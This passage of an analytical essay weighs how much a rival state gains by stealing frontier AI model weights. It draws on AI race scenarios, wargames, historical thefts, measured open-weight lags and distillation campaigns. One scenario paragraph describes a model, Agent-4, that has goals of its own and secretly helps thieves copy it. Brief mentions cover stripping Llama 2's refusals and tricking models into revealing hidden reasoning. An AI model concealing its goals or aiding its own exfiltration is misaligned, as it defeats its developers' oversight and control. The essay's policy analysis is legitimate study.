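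First, the weights are too large to steal quickly. Agent-3 fills about 10 terabytes, and OpenBrain closes many of its data centers' fast internet connections, so a theft like the first would now take more than three months. By then, DeepCent would have a model as good as the one it was stealing.

A commentator who reviewed the scenario before publication replied that China would probably have succeeded again. The commentator argued that developers are moving towards smaller models that get more of their ability from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error on practice tasks. A thief may also be able to compress a model before sending it out, or take only what the later training added. Limits on uploads would then protect less than assumed. In Dean's own forecast, OpenBrain takes about 12 months to get from the third of RAND's five security levels to the fifth, even with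 the government's help, which leaves time for another attempt.

The argument that DeepCent had little left to gain is even weaker. If two months of OpenBrain's work equal years of ordinary research, DeepCent would have a strong reason to want the next model.

More thefts alone would not put China ahead, because DeepCent would still trail OpenBrain by the time it took to copy each model. But they would make DeepCent's shortage of compute matter less, since OpenBrain would be doing the expensive training for both. A country that could copy every new model within three weeks would have superintelligence at most three weeks after the leader. Whether it had lost by then would depend on what the leader could do in that time.

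AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario in the same style, does include a second theft, and this time China takes the lead. OpenBrain now has two strong American competitors only a month behind it. China steals Agent-2 as before, and in October 2027 it steals Agent-4, which has goals of its own and secretly lets the thieves in. The American government, unaware of the second theft, concludes that Agent-4 is probably untrustworthy and orders OpenBrain to shut it down. DeepCent soon freezes its copies too, but by then it has used them to make its own model nearly as good. The United States falls behind because it no longer has its best model.

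The story is fictional, but it meets the condition for overtaking. Copying Agent-4 brought DeepCent roughly level, and the American shutdown put it ahead. A leader that pauses for safety is relying on its lead to keep it ahead during the pause, and an undetected theft may have already erased that lead.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts in November 2026. All of them now expect that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They started from an estimate by METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. They calculate that AI accounts for a 1.7-times speedup, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

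The authors think that if developers build such an AI soon, China could probably steal its training recipe and might also be able to take the weights. The difference matters because the weights are the main prize in *AI 2027*, and a state with only the recipe would still have to train the model itself. A state that got both would be better placed to build the next model than DeepCent was after August.

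By the update's estimate, the equivalent of the scenario's February 2027 theft would have happened around September 2026. Nobody has reported such a theft, but that is only weak evidence that none happened.

### Theft joined with sabotage

Copying a model leaves the victim's project intact, so a thief who wanted to get ahead could try to damage it as well. An insider who can copy weights from a server may also be able to corrupt training data or plant a bug in the code. Dean expects both sides to prefer hidden sabotage at first, because a lasting bug can delay research for weeks or months.

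To win, Y would have to slow X's research a great deal. If Y has half of X's compute and needs two months to get the stolen model running, it finishes after 18 months. It must slow X's research by more than 56% over that whole period. If Y has a fifth of X's compute, it must slow X by more than 81%. Dean forecasts that by December 2027 China would be slowing American research by 5%, while the United States would be slowing China's by 40%.

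Sabotage favors the leader in this forecast because better models are better at hacking. Dean asked ten people at a workshop on AI security how large an advantage one side would need to slow the other by about a third. Their answers suggested that its AI would have to handle hacking tasks roughly 10 to 50 times as long as those the other side's AI could handle. A thief with a copy of the victim's model would start with no advantage because both sides would have the same model.

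These are guesses from a small group, and the people who wrote the scenario were unsure how attack and defense would compare. One of them has said they assumed the two sides' sabotage would roughly cancel out. That assumption fits Dean's April 2027 figures of 2% and 3% much better than the lopsided December ones. If attack were far easier than defense, both projects might slow down a great deal, and the one with better-protected data centers could come out ahead regardless of which had the better model.

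A thief could also attack without AI. In *AI 2027*, Chinese hawks want to move against Taiwan, which makes more than 80% of American AI chips. Such a move would stop the victim from adding compute, but the victim would keep the chips it already had, and in a race with eight months left, those probably matter more than future ones.

Another drawback of sabotage for the thief is that it draws attention. In the same poll, participants put the chance that the American government would learn of a theft within a month at about 47%. A thief who stays quiet therefore has a fair chance that the victim will keep serving customers and testing for safety at its usual pace. Attacking the victim's data centers would probably disrupt that work and reveal that something was wrong.

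### What players did in simulation games

Nobody has watched real governments make these choices, but researchers have watched people act them out in a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising. Two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. They compete to build "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. All teams choose their actions at the same time and can keep them secret. A facilitator then decides the results, often by rolling dice.

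*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. It lists the theft of weights or algorithmic secrets as "one of the most common things seen in all games", but gives no count. Late in the game, one alliance often led in AI research while the other led in hacking. A theft on the final turn could then change the race immediately, and players who had neglected security found that their research had helped the other side.

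Some thefts led to further attacks and some to negotiations, while in other games nobody responded and both sides went ahead. In quite a few games, the second-place alliance attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, whether or not there had been a theft. No team delayed its final system because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. These games resemble the X and Y example, in which the fear of losing does more harm than the theft itself.

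The games are weak evidence about how real states would behave. The three facilitators designed the game, ran it, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper, as they acknowledge. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players came from Europe and North America and were already interested in AI risk, and how well they imitated the Chinese leadership is unknown. The designers also gave every team a "cyber power" score that determined whether a theft succeeded, so players had good reason to steal. The games do suggest, unsurprisingly, that people who are told to think like rivals readily turn to theft.

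The game results are even weaker evidence on whether a theft would put the thief ahead of the victim. More than one team often reached the goal on the final turn, so the usual outcome looks more like a tie. But a turn stands for about two years, since American elections come every second turn. A thief who needed two months to get a stolen model running and one who needed twenty could both finish in the same turn as the victim. The game therefore can't show a lead of a few months, which may be the only lead left after a theft.

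## What happened when rivals stole from the sole holder of earlier technologies?

Nobody has tested the arithmetic of an AI race on real projects. But rivals have stolen other technologies from a sole holder or a clear leader, and historians and economists have studied what followed. The result depended more on how much the thief still had to build than on how much it took. The useful facts in each case are therefore who held the technology, what the thief took, what the thief lacked and what changed.

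### The atomic bomb

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb. It had built the bomb in the Manhattan Project, with British and Canadian help, and Soviet intelligence had several sources inside the project. The most valuable was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory. In June 1945, weeks before the first test, he gave a Soviet courier a sketch of the plutonium bomb with its main dimensions. The bomb used a shell of explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction started, and squeezing it evenly had been one of the hardest problems at Los Alamos. Theodore Hall, a physicist who began spying as a teenager, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, passed on parts of the same design, so Soviet scientists could compare the accounts. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb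 Secrets*, some of the spies thought no country should have a monopoly on such a weapon.

The Soviet Union still lacked plutonium. Making it takes a reactor and many tons of uranium, and in 1945 Soviet geologists knew of very little ore in the country. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, tried to buy up the world's high-grade ore and thought a Soviet bomb might take up to twenty years. But Soviet search teams found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in occupied Germany. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, thought this find alone had saved about a year. Miners, many of them forced laborers, then dug more ore in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia. The first Soviet reactor for making plutonium started up in June 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

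A CIA review of a Fuchs biography calls the 1949 Soviet test "the direct result" of Soviet infiltration of the Manhattan Project. Historians usually credit espionage with saving one to two years, according to MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular account. David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence. These judgments are compatible. The 1949 bomb was a close copy of the American one because Lavrentiy Beria, the security chief in charge of the project, wanted a design that was sure to work. But Soviet physicists also had their own design, which weighed about half as much as the copy and was nearly twice as powerful when they tested it in 1951.

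The first Soviet atomic test came 49 months after the first American one. If spying saved two years, it cut the American lead from 73 months to 49, or by a third. If it saved one year, it cut the lead by a fifth. An even better description of the bomb would hardly have saved more time, because the plutonium for it wasn't ready until 1949.

The test shocked the West. The CIA had just estimated that the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953. The biologist Max Perutz, writing in the London Review of Books article *Klaus Fuchs*, recalled believing that Stalin had first heard of the American bomb from President Truman in the summer of 1945. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb to go ahead, and that spring his advisers called for a huge military build-up. The Soviet Union had ended the American monopoly but was still far behind, with about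 five warheads at the end of 1950 compared with about 300 for the United States. Historians still disagree about how far the bomb encouraged Stalin to approve North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was a hacking tool that belonged to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. It exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing that let an attacker take over a computer across a network without the user clicking on anything. Former NSA employees told the *Washington Post* that the agency had used it for more than five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools in 2016 and released EternalBlue on 14 April 2017. Nobody has publicly established who the group was or how it got the tools. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw on 14 March, reportedly after a warning from the NSA.

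People who downloaded EternalBlue needed only some harmful software for it to deliver and one of the many computers whose owners had not installed the patch. WannaCry appeared four weeks later, on 12 May. It encrypted a computer's files, demanded a ransom and used EternalBlue to spread to other machines. Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that it hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. A British researcher stopped the main outbreak within hours by registering a web address that the program checked before running.

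The attackers collected only about $140,000 in ransoms, but Cyence, a firm that models cyber risk, put the total damage at $4 billion. Britain's health department estimated the cost to the National Health Service at £92 million.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. The American and British governments attributed it to Russian military intelligence. Tom Bossert, a former White House homeland security adviser, confirmed to *Wired* a government estimate of more than $10 billion in damage. The shipping company Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million. EternalBlue can't account for all of this damage, because NotPetya started in a hijacked update of Ukrainian accounting software and also spread with passwords it found on infected machines, so it could reach patched computers too.

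Neither attack put North Korea or Russia ahead of the NSA in hacking, but one ability that many defenders were unprepared for was enough to cause billions of dollars of damage, even with a patch available. The NSA may also have been wrong to think that only it had such tools. Symantec, a security company, reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using versions of other NSA tools since March 2016, more than a year before the release of EternalBlue.

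### Stealth fighters

When the F-22 entered service in 2005, no other country had a stealth fighter of its generation. Gilli and Gilli (2019) report in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and accessed about fifty terabytes of data, including designs for American stealth fighters. Hackers also targeted the many companies working on the newer F-35. According to Jeffrey Ladish in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, they broke into the less secure contractors first and used that access to reach others.

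China still lacked much of what it takes to build such an aircraft. Gilli and Gilli argue that a thief needs absorptive capacity, meaning laboratories, machine tools and trained workers nearly as good as the victim's. It also needs tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work and can't fully write down. In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, Mauro Gilli added that stolen plans may be out of date, hard to understand for anyone who wasn't there when the engineers drew them up, or missing instructions for fitting the parts together.

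Stealth aircraft must be built so precisely that three screws sticking out by less than an eighth of an inch can make one visible to radar. In an earlier case, the spy John Walker and his accomplices helped the Soviet Union learn how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to copy the propellers. In the early 1980s, the Soviets bought better machines from a Toshiba subsidiary, in breach of Western export controls.

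Even the owner can lose tacit knowledge. When the United States needed more of a warhead material code-named Fogbank, it had few records of the manufacturing process, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. Making the material again took ten years and more than $90 million.

China put its own stealth fighter, the J-20, into service in 2017, about twenty years after starting work on it. Gilli and Gilli judged it inferior to the F-22, mainly because of its engines, even though China spent about $22 billion developing fighter engines between 2010 and 2015. They contrast this with Imperial Germany, which took only three to five years to match Britain's *Dreadnought*, the battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete in 1906. Germany had little access to British designs, so they attribute the difference to weapons having become much more complex. That is probably right, but Germany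 also started closer to its rival than China did. It already had the steelmaker Krupp, whose armor was better than Britain's, while China was starting from Soviet aircraft of the 1950s and 1960s.

China's effort also looks better now than it did in 2019. Even then, a critic pointed out in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that China was ahead of every country except the United States in stealth. By 2023 the J-20 was flying with Chinese engines, and in December 2024 people photographed two new Chinese tailless combat aircraft in flight. In The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023), the analyst Matt McInnis estimates that China has narrowed its gap with the West from 20 or 30 years to 10 or 15. He credits both espionage and Russian help, and nobody has separated their effects. The theft probably narrowed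 the American lead, but slowly, and China had to spend a great deal of its own money to benefit from it.

### East Germany's industrial spies

East Germany provides the best measurement of what stolen technology is worth. The technology belonged to many Western companies rather than a single owner, and a trade embargo stopped them from selling much of it to the communist bloc. The Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, logged every technical item its informants sent from the West, with keywords describing the content. The database survived the fall of the regime.

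Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used the database to estimate how much the spying helped. They matched 151,627 items to 16 branches of industry, then examined whether branches that received more secrets later caught up faster with their West German counterparts in productivity, meaning output from a given amount of labor and capital.

This correlation could mislead, because the Stasi may have sent its spies wherever East German industry was about to fall behind. The working-paper version of the study (Glitz and Meyersson 2017) describes two ways around the problem. One uses only the flow of secrets predicted from the informants already in place in 1970. The other uses the departure of productive informants, who often stopped for reasons such as retirement or losing a job. Both methods gave effects at least as large as the simple estimate. The economists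 also compared West Germany with 18 other developed countries that never received the stolen material, and found a weak association for Luxembourg and none for the rest.

The published estimate is that, without the spying, East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the gain at roughly €10 billion a year. That was an excellent return on a small intelligence budget, but West German industry was still nearly three times as productive as East German industry in 1989.

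The gap even widened in computers and electronics, the spies' main target. The working paper's figures imply that West German productivity in that branch was 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989. Without the spying, the ratio would have been 6.6.

The East Germans often lacked the skill to use the secrets they stole. Secrets had about six times as much effect in the quarter of cases where a branch of industry was closest to West German productivity as in the third quarter. In the quarter furthest behind, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

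Spying also displaced research, since branches that received more secrets later filed fewer patents. OODA Loop quotes Meyersson calling espionage "a way to keep up" and "not a strategy to become a world leader". Kristie Macrakis, a historian who spent more than a decade on the Stasi's files, agreed with the study's findings, according to Georgia Tech. She has argued that the spying ultimately failed.

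### The LLaMA leak

The leak of Meta's LLaMA model is a useful contrast because Meta was not the leader. OpenAI already had better models, although it kept their weights private. When someone posted LLaMA's weights online in March 2023, the people who downloaded them needed only a computer with enough memory to run them. About a week later, a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop. Stanford researchers soon trained that version to follow instructions for less than $600.

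The leak briefly gave outsiders a better model than any that developers had openly published. In May, the American company MosaicML released a model about as good as the smallest LLaMA, and an institute in Abu Dhabi released one that ranked above the largest LLaMA on a popular leaderboard. In July, Meta published the improved Llama 2 for almost anyone to use. So the public got this level of ability perhaps two to five months early.

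Hobbyists and researchers learned a lot from LLaMA, and nobody has documented a major attack that depended on it. This is at most mildly reassuring, because the model was too weak to help much with such an attack. Training LLaMA to refuse harmful requests wouldn't have stopped a determined user, since Ladish's organization, Palisade Research, later removed Llama 2's refusals for a few hundred dollars.

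### Where the comparisons hold and where they fail

In most of these cases, one can roughly date both the theft and the first use of what the thief took.

| Case | What the thief received | What the thief or user had to supply | Time to first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | A description of the design | Uranium, reactors and plutonium | About 4 years |
| Chinese stealth fighter | Designs and technical data | Engines, precise manufacturing and experience | About 10 years |
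| EternalBlue | Working software | Harmful software and unpatched targets | 4 weeks after publication |
| LLaMA | Working weights | A computer with enough memory | About a week |

Weights belong with the lower rows because they are a finished product. Gilli and Gilli's argument therefore hardly applies to someone who only wants to use a stolen model. It applies more to someone who wants to build the next one, or to put the stolen one into a fighter aircraft. Gilli and Gilli expected that integrating AI into weapons would itself take heavy investment and much trial and error.

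Chips are a bottleneck for large-scale uses of a stolen model, much as uranium was for the Soviet bomb. The Soviet record gives reason not to rely on such bottlenecks, because Groves overestimated how long the bomb would take by more than fifteen years, and Moscow found a seller for the milling machines it wanted. A shortage of chips is also less limiting than a shortage of plutonium, since a thief with only a few dozen chips can still run a few copies of the model, while a country with half the plutonium it needs can't build a bomb.

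The East German results are compatible with the idea that a thief far behind the leader gains the most, because they concern information that engineers had to understand and apply. Engineers close to the frontier were better at that. A stolen model does much of this work itself, so even a thief far behind can benefit from it. If the same pattern holds in AI, stolen algorithmic insights would be worth most to a close follower, while stolen weights would be worth most to a thief with nothing comparable. A diffused world has many close followers, so its developers may have more to fear from losing their methods than their weights.

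A stolen model also becomes outdated much sooner than a stolen bomb design. A bomb of the 1945 design can still destroy a city, which is why even five of them worried US officials. But a copied model is harder to patch against than EternalBlue. Microsoft could fix the one vulnerability that EternalBlue used, while defenders would have to fix the flaws a copied model found one by one, because no patch can remove its general abilities.

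American aircraft picked up radioactivity from the Soviet nuclear test within days, and Truman could respond within months. The victim of an AI model theft may find out much later, because a data center running a stolen model gives off no such signal.

The largest difference from the earlier technologies is that a stolen AI model could help the thief develop its successor. Soviet physicists had to design the next bomb themselves, and Chinese engineers had to work out why their engines failed. The delays of four and ten years may therefore be a poor guide to how long a state with plenty of chips would need to build on a stolen model.

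## How much does a rival state gain when many developers are near the frontier?

A state gains little from stealing the leader's model if it already has one nearly as good. Suppose its own developers are four months behind and keep pace with the leader, and it needs two months to get the stolen model running. It then has two months of use before its own developers produce a model as good. In the concentrated world, a state 18 months behind would have 16 months. On this reasoning, one theft is worth about an eighth as much in the diffused world as in the concentrated one.

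That holds if the gap is about four months and a month is worth the same in both worlds, but both assumptions are doubtful. Researchers have measured the gap in several ways, but only between released models, and a thief might take an unreleased one.

### How researchers measure the gap

Researchers measure how far a follower trails the leaders by scoring models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and finding how long ago the leaders had a model as good as the follower's best. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind at release.

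Other measurements use different tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on how long a task each model can complete. A 2026 online analysis measures, separately for 17 benchmarks, how long open-weight models took to reach each score after a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private.

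| Source | Period | Models that lag | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Open-weight | 3 to 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI | 2023 to about the end of 2025 | Chinese | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open-weight | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Online analysis | 2026 | Open-weight | 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks, 8 to 10 on private ones |
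| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open-weight | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Open-weight | 93 days |

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones vary partly because of the rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Scores are uncertain, so for its 2026 figure Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the results. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the gap rose from four months to six.

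The Chinese gap also differs from the open-weight gap partly because Epoch AI averages them differently, even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. Its October 2025 open-weight figure gives equal weight to every level of ability, while its Chinese figure gives equal weight to every day. Chinese developers took 14 months to match GPT-4, and that long wait counts for more in an average over days.

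The lag also depends on the date of measurement. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind by Raschka's count. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows daily until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Raschka found that several earlier flagship models were roughly two to six months behind at release.

It is unclear whether the gap is growing. Mozilla's figures imply that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in under a year. The online analysis found instead that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has widened since.

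The 8 to 10 months measured on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't study in advance, is probably the most useful figure for judging a theft. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, and Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private ones. An intelligence service wants a model for its own work, which resembles a private test more than a public one. The private figure is still imperfect, because some of the eight benchmarks had partly leaked, and testers often ran the Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose errors can lower a model's score.

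The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) broadly agrees. It judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the best open-weight model at its release but still behind the American frontier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a similar lag in hacking ability of 4 to 7 months.

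### Looking back and looking forward

All these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A thief cares about how long it would take to reach the leader's present level without the theft. The pseudonymous writer scaling01 calls this the forward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* It is harder to estimate because it depends on future compute, talent and help from AI.

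The two gaps are equal only if both sides progress at the same speed. If the follower progresses f times as fast as the leader did over the same stretch, then

forward-looking gap = backward-looking gap ÷ f

A country four months behind that works at half the leader's pace needs eight months to reach the leader's current level. One reason to expect a slower pace in China is that, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. But a follower knows which approaches worked, and copying them takes less compute than finding them.

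### Unreleased models

The main objection to the small-gap argument is that a spy would steal a company's newest model rather than a released one. That model might be months from release or not meant for release at all. Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimates leave out unreleased models, and that developers may hold back their best ones for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the scores earlier with private models.

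In principle, the gap a theft closes is the public gap plus the time the leader has held back its best model, minus the time the rival's companies have held back theirs. The subtraction is needed because the rival's government can presumably use its own companies' private models. If the public gap is four months, the American company has held its model back for five, and the Chinese company has held its own back for one, the theft closes a gap of eight months. Nobody outside the companies knows how long the models have really been held back.

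OpenAI's o3 gives a rough idea of how much this can matter. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI announced the model on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. In January, while o3 was still unreleased, DeepSeek released R1, which Raschka puts 130 days behind the best closed model. Comparing released models that month would have suggested that a theft could save China about four months.

But a spy could have copied o3 as early as December 2024, when it was announced. In Epoch AI's scores, the first Chinese model to beat o3 appears to be Kimi K2.5, which came out 13 months later, in January 2026, and scored less than one point higher. About four of those months passed before o3's public release, and the other nine after it.

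The 13-month gain is an upper estimate. The scores are uncertain by several points, so a Chinese model may have matched o3 well before January 2026, perhaps as early as the summer of 2025. OpenAI may also have improved o3 between announcing and releasing it. o3 was an unusually large step, so a thief who took another model would probably have gained less. But a gain of seven or eight months would still have been about twice what the public comparison suggested.

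Competition should usually keep companies from holding a new model back for long. A company with close rivals loses customers if it delays releasing a better model, whereas a sole leader can wait. This advantage of the diffused world would shrink if a model became more valuable as an in-house researcher than as a product, because companies would then have a reason to keep it private however many competitors they had.

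### What has to cross the border

Competition among American companies does not reduce what China gains from a theft if they all keep their weights private, although it gives China more places to steal from. China gains less when the best model it can already run is closer to the stolen one, and today that model is usually Chinese. In Raschka's comparison, the best American open-weight model on 3 December was Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind, compared with 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese developers disappeared and the American ones kept publishing as before, a theft would close a gap of nearly six months for China instead of about three.

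A state with enough chips but no strong developer can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so in December 2026 it would also start about three months behind. But that depends on Moonshot choosing to publish its weights. If Moonshot and its Chinese competitors stopped publishing their best weights, China's gap would stay the same, while everyone else's would grow to Ergo's six months.

People in a rival state can use an American model without having its weights. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes a busy market in China for access to American models that their developers do not offer there. Resellers, known as transfer stations, buy or fake accounts and route customers' requests through servers in places such as Hong Kong and Singapore. The largest reseller of access to Claude had recorded more than 50,000 transactions.

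For a programmer, that access is nearly as good as having the model. It is much less useful to an intelligence service, because every request goes to the American company or its cloud provider, which may be able to read it. A service that wants to analyze secret documents or plan an operation needs a model on its own machines. A theft might therefore greatly improve the AI available for the state's secret work while barely changing what the rest of the country's economy can use.

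### Distillation as a substitute for theft

Distillation gives a rival part of what it would gain by stealing a model, without a break-in. CNAS lists four ways to use the better model:

- The better model writes new training examples, such as difficult problems with worked solutions.
- It reveals its step-by-step reasoning, which many American companies hide but users can sometimes trick a model into showing.
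- It sorts good training data from bad.
- It grades the other model's attempts during reinforcement learning. This helps most with work that is hard to check automatically, such as translating a large program into another programming language.

American companies have accused several Chinese companies of breaking their rules by doing this. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing so through more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, in AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them and Moonshot for over 3.4 million. That leaves very few for DeepSeek. CNAS reports that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

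In June Anthropic made a larger accusation, against Alibaba, involving 28.8 million queries from nearly 25,000 accounts. Alibaba denied it. Most of the evidence is in the records of Anthropic, a competitor of Alibaba, so outsiders have little to judge by. Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that Moonshot faced similar charges again in July. The White House had complained in April of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, and in September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory.

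The volumes are large for training data. CNAS cites Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, and compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that DeepSeek used in training R1. Even a third of the total would be 8 to 21 times as large as DeepSeek's set. That is about one order of magnitude, though CNAS describes the difference as "orders of magnitude". At the same number of tokens per exchange, the alleged Alibaba campaign would have produced 270 to 720 billion tokens.

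### How much does distillation help?

Nobody has a good estimate of how many months a rival state gains. CNAS says that measuring the gain directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders have neither the starting model nor the data, and each run could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

CNAS relies instead on indirect evidence, such as Epoch AI's benchmark results and remarks by Chinese researchers about their industry's reliance on distillation. CNAS also argues that capable companies in a fierce market would be unlikely to run distillation campaigns that didn't benefit them. But that shows only that distillation is worth its low price. A company might save a few million dollars on human-written examples and be no closer to the frontier.

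People who train models are more skeptical. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), written by an employee of the AI company Zyphra, says that distilled data mostly prepares a model for reinforcement learning, which produces the big gains. On this view, Chinese companies distill because it is cheaper and easier than hiring experts, whom they could find in China. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, doubts that using the strongest models as graders would help much either, because their grades are unreliable and the cost would be too high. But he thinks the best models have become more useful teachers for one kind of work, operating tools and computers over many steps.

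Sources also disagree about how good a distilled model can get. The White House memorandum said such models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on some benchmarks. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) replies that this is no longer consistently true, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. Both could be right, because a distilled model can surpass the original at a skill its developer trains separately and still be worse at most others. The larger gap on private benchmarks fits the White House's description, but the same gap would appear if Chinese companies concentrated on the skills that public benchmarks test.

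A rival can't begin distilling a model until it has access to it. MiniMax's quick switch suggests that a rival can start collecting the model's answers almost at once, but it must then train on them. If that takes about three months, as Epoch AI estimates for a new training run, a developer that depended on distillation would stay at least three months behind the released frontier, and further behind the unreleased one. The observed lag of two to six months is compatible with that, but also with Chinese developers doing most of the work themselves.

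Distillation can therefore substitute for theft mainly when a model has been released. A country that can distill this month's public model has less reason to risk a spy to get its weights. Theft keeps its full value for unreleased models, which outsiders can't distill. The measured gaps already reflect whatever distillation contributes. If American companies managed to stop it, Chinese developers might fall further behind, and a stolen model would be worth more to them.

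### When a few months matter

In *AI 2027*, the amount of research done in a month keeps growing, whereas the small-gap argument treats a month as a fixed amount of progress. Suppose AI now doubles the leader's pace of research, this speedup doubles every four months, and a rival follows the same path four months behind. The table shows how much research separates the two, measured by how long it would take people working without AI.

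| Date | Leader's speedup | Rival's speedup | Research separating them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2 times | 1 time | 6 months |
| In 4 months | 4 times | 2 times | 12 months |
| In 8 months | 8 times | 4 times | 23 months |
| In 12 months | 16 times | 8 times | 46 months |

In the last row, a theft that still closes a gap of only four calendar months gives the rival the equivalent of nearly four years of ordinary research. The doubling time is invented, and progress could run into limits well before then. But a diffused world might not stay diffused, because two countries could remain four months apart while the difference in what their models can do keeps growing.

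How much a four-month delay matters depends on what can happen in that time. If the leader could use its model to disable the rival's weapons or data centers within four months, a theft that removed most of the delay might be extremely valuable to the rival. If new abilities take years to turn into factories and armies, four months would make little difference, even if a lot of research were done in that time.

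A small gain can also decide a close race. Consider again a Chinese project with two thirds of the country's chips. In December 2025 it would have had about 1.5 times as much compute for research as OpenAI had left after serving customers. Suppose research speed is proportional to compute, OpenAI needs eight months to reach some decisive system, and the Chinese project starts behind by an amount of work that would take OpenAI four months. The project then has to do work that would take OpenAI twelve months, which it finishes in eight, at the same time as OpenAI. If it instead steals OpenAI's model at the start and needs two months to get it running, the remaining work would take OpenAI eight months but takes the project 5.3. It then finishes after 7.3 months, about three weeks before OpenAI.

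In the concentrated example of X and Y, by contrast, stealing saved Y 18 months, and Y still lost by 32 months. The time saved is therefore a poor guide to whether a theft changes the winner. With a smaller gap, a theft saves less time, but the race is also closer, so a smaller saving can change who wins.

This example is generous to China, which has not pooled its chips and would probably have caught up already if it could work 50% faster than the leading American company. If OpenAI stopped serving customers, it would finish in four months and win with or without the theft. Other American companies near the frontier would also be in the race, and one of them might have more compute to spare. These choices about compute change the finish dates by months, compared with weeks for the theft.

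Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, similarly expects that if the United States and China each stole from the other, they would end up about equal except in compute. That seems roughly right, since thieves can copy weights and methods but not chips. Continual theft would in effect turn a concentrated world into a diffused one, at least for the states that steal.

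The exception for compute is large. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, although the gap between single projects would be much smaller if China pooled its chips. The exchange would also be lopsided while the United States leads, because American companies can already download most of the best Chinese models and would have less to steal.

To stay equal with the leader, the thief would also have to steal repeatedly and quickly. If research sped up as in the table, a two-month copying delay would still leave the thief more than a year of ordinary research behind once the leader was working eight times as fast.

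## What changes when the thief is a criminal or terrorist group?

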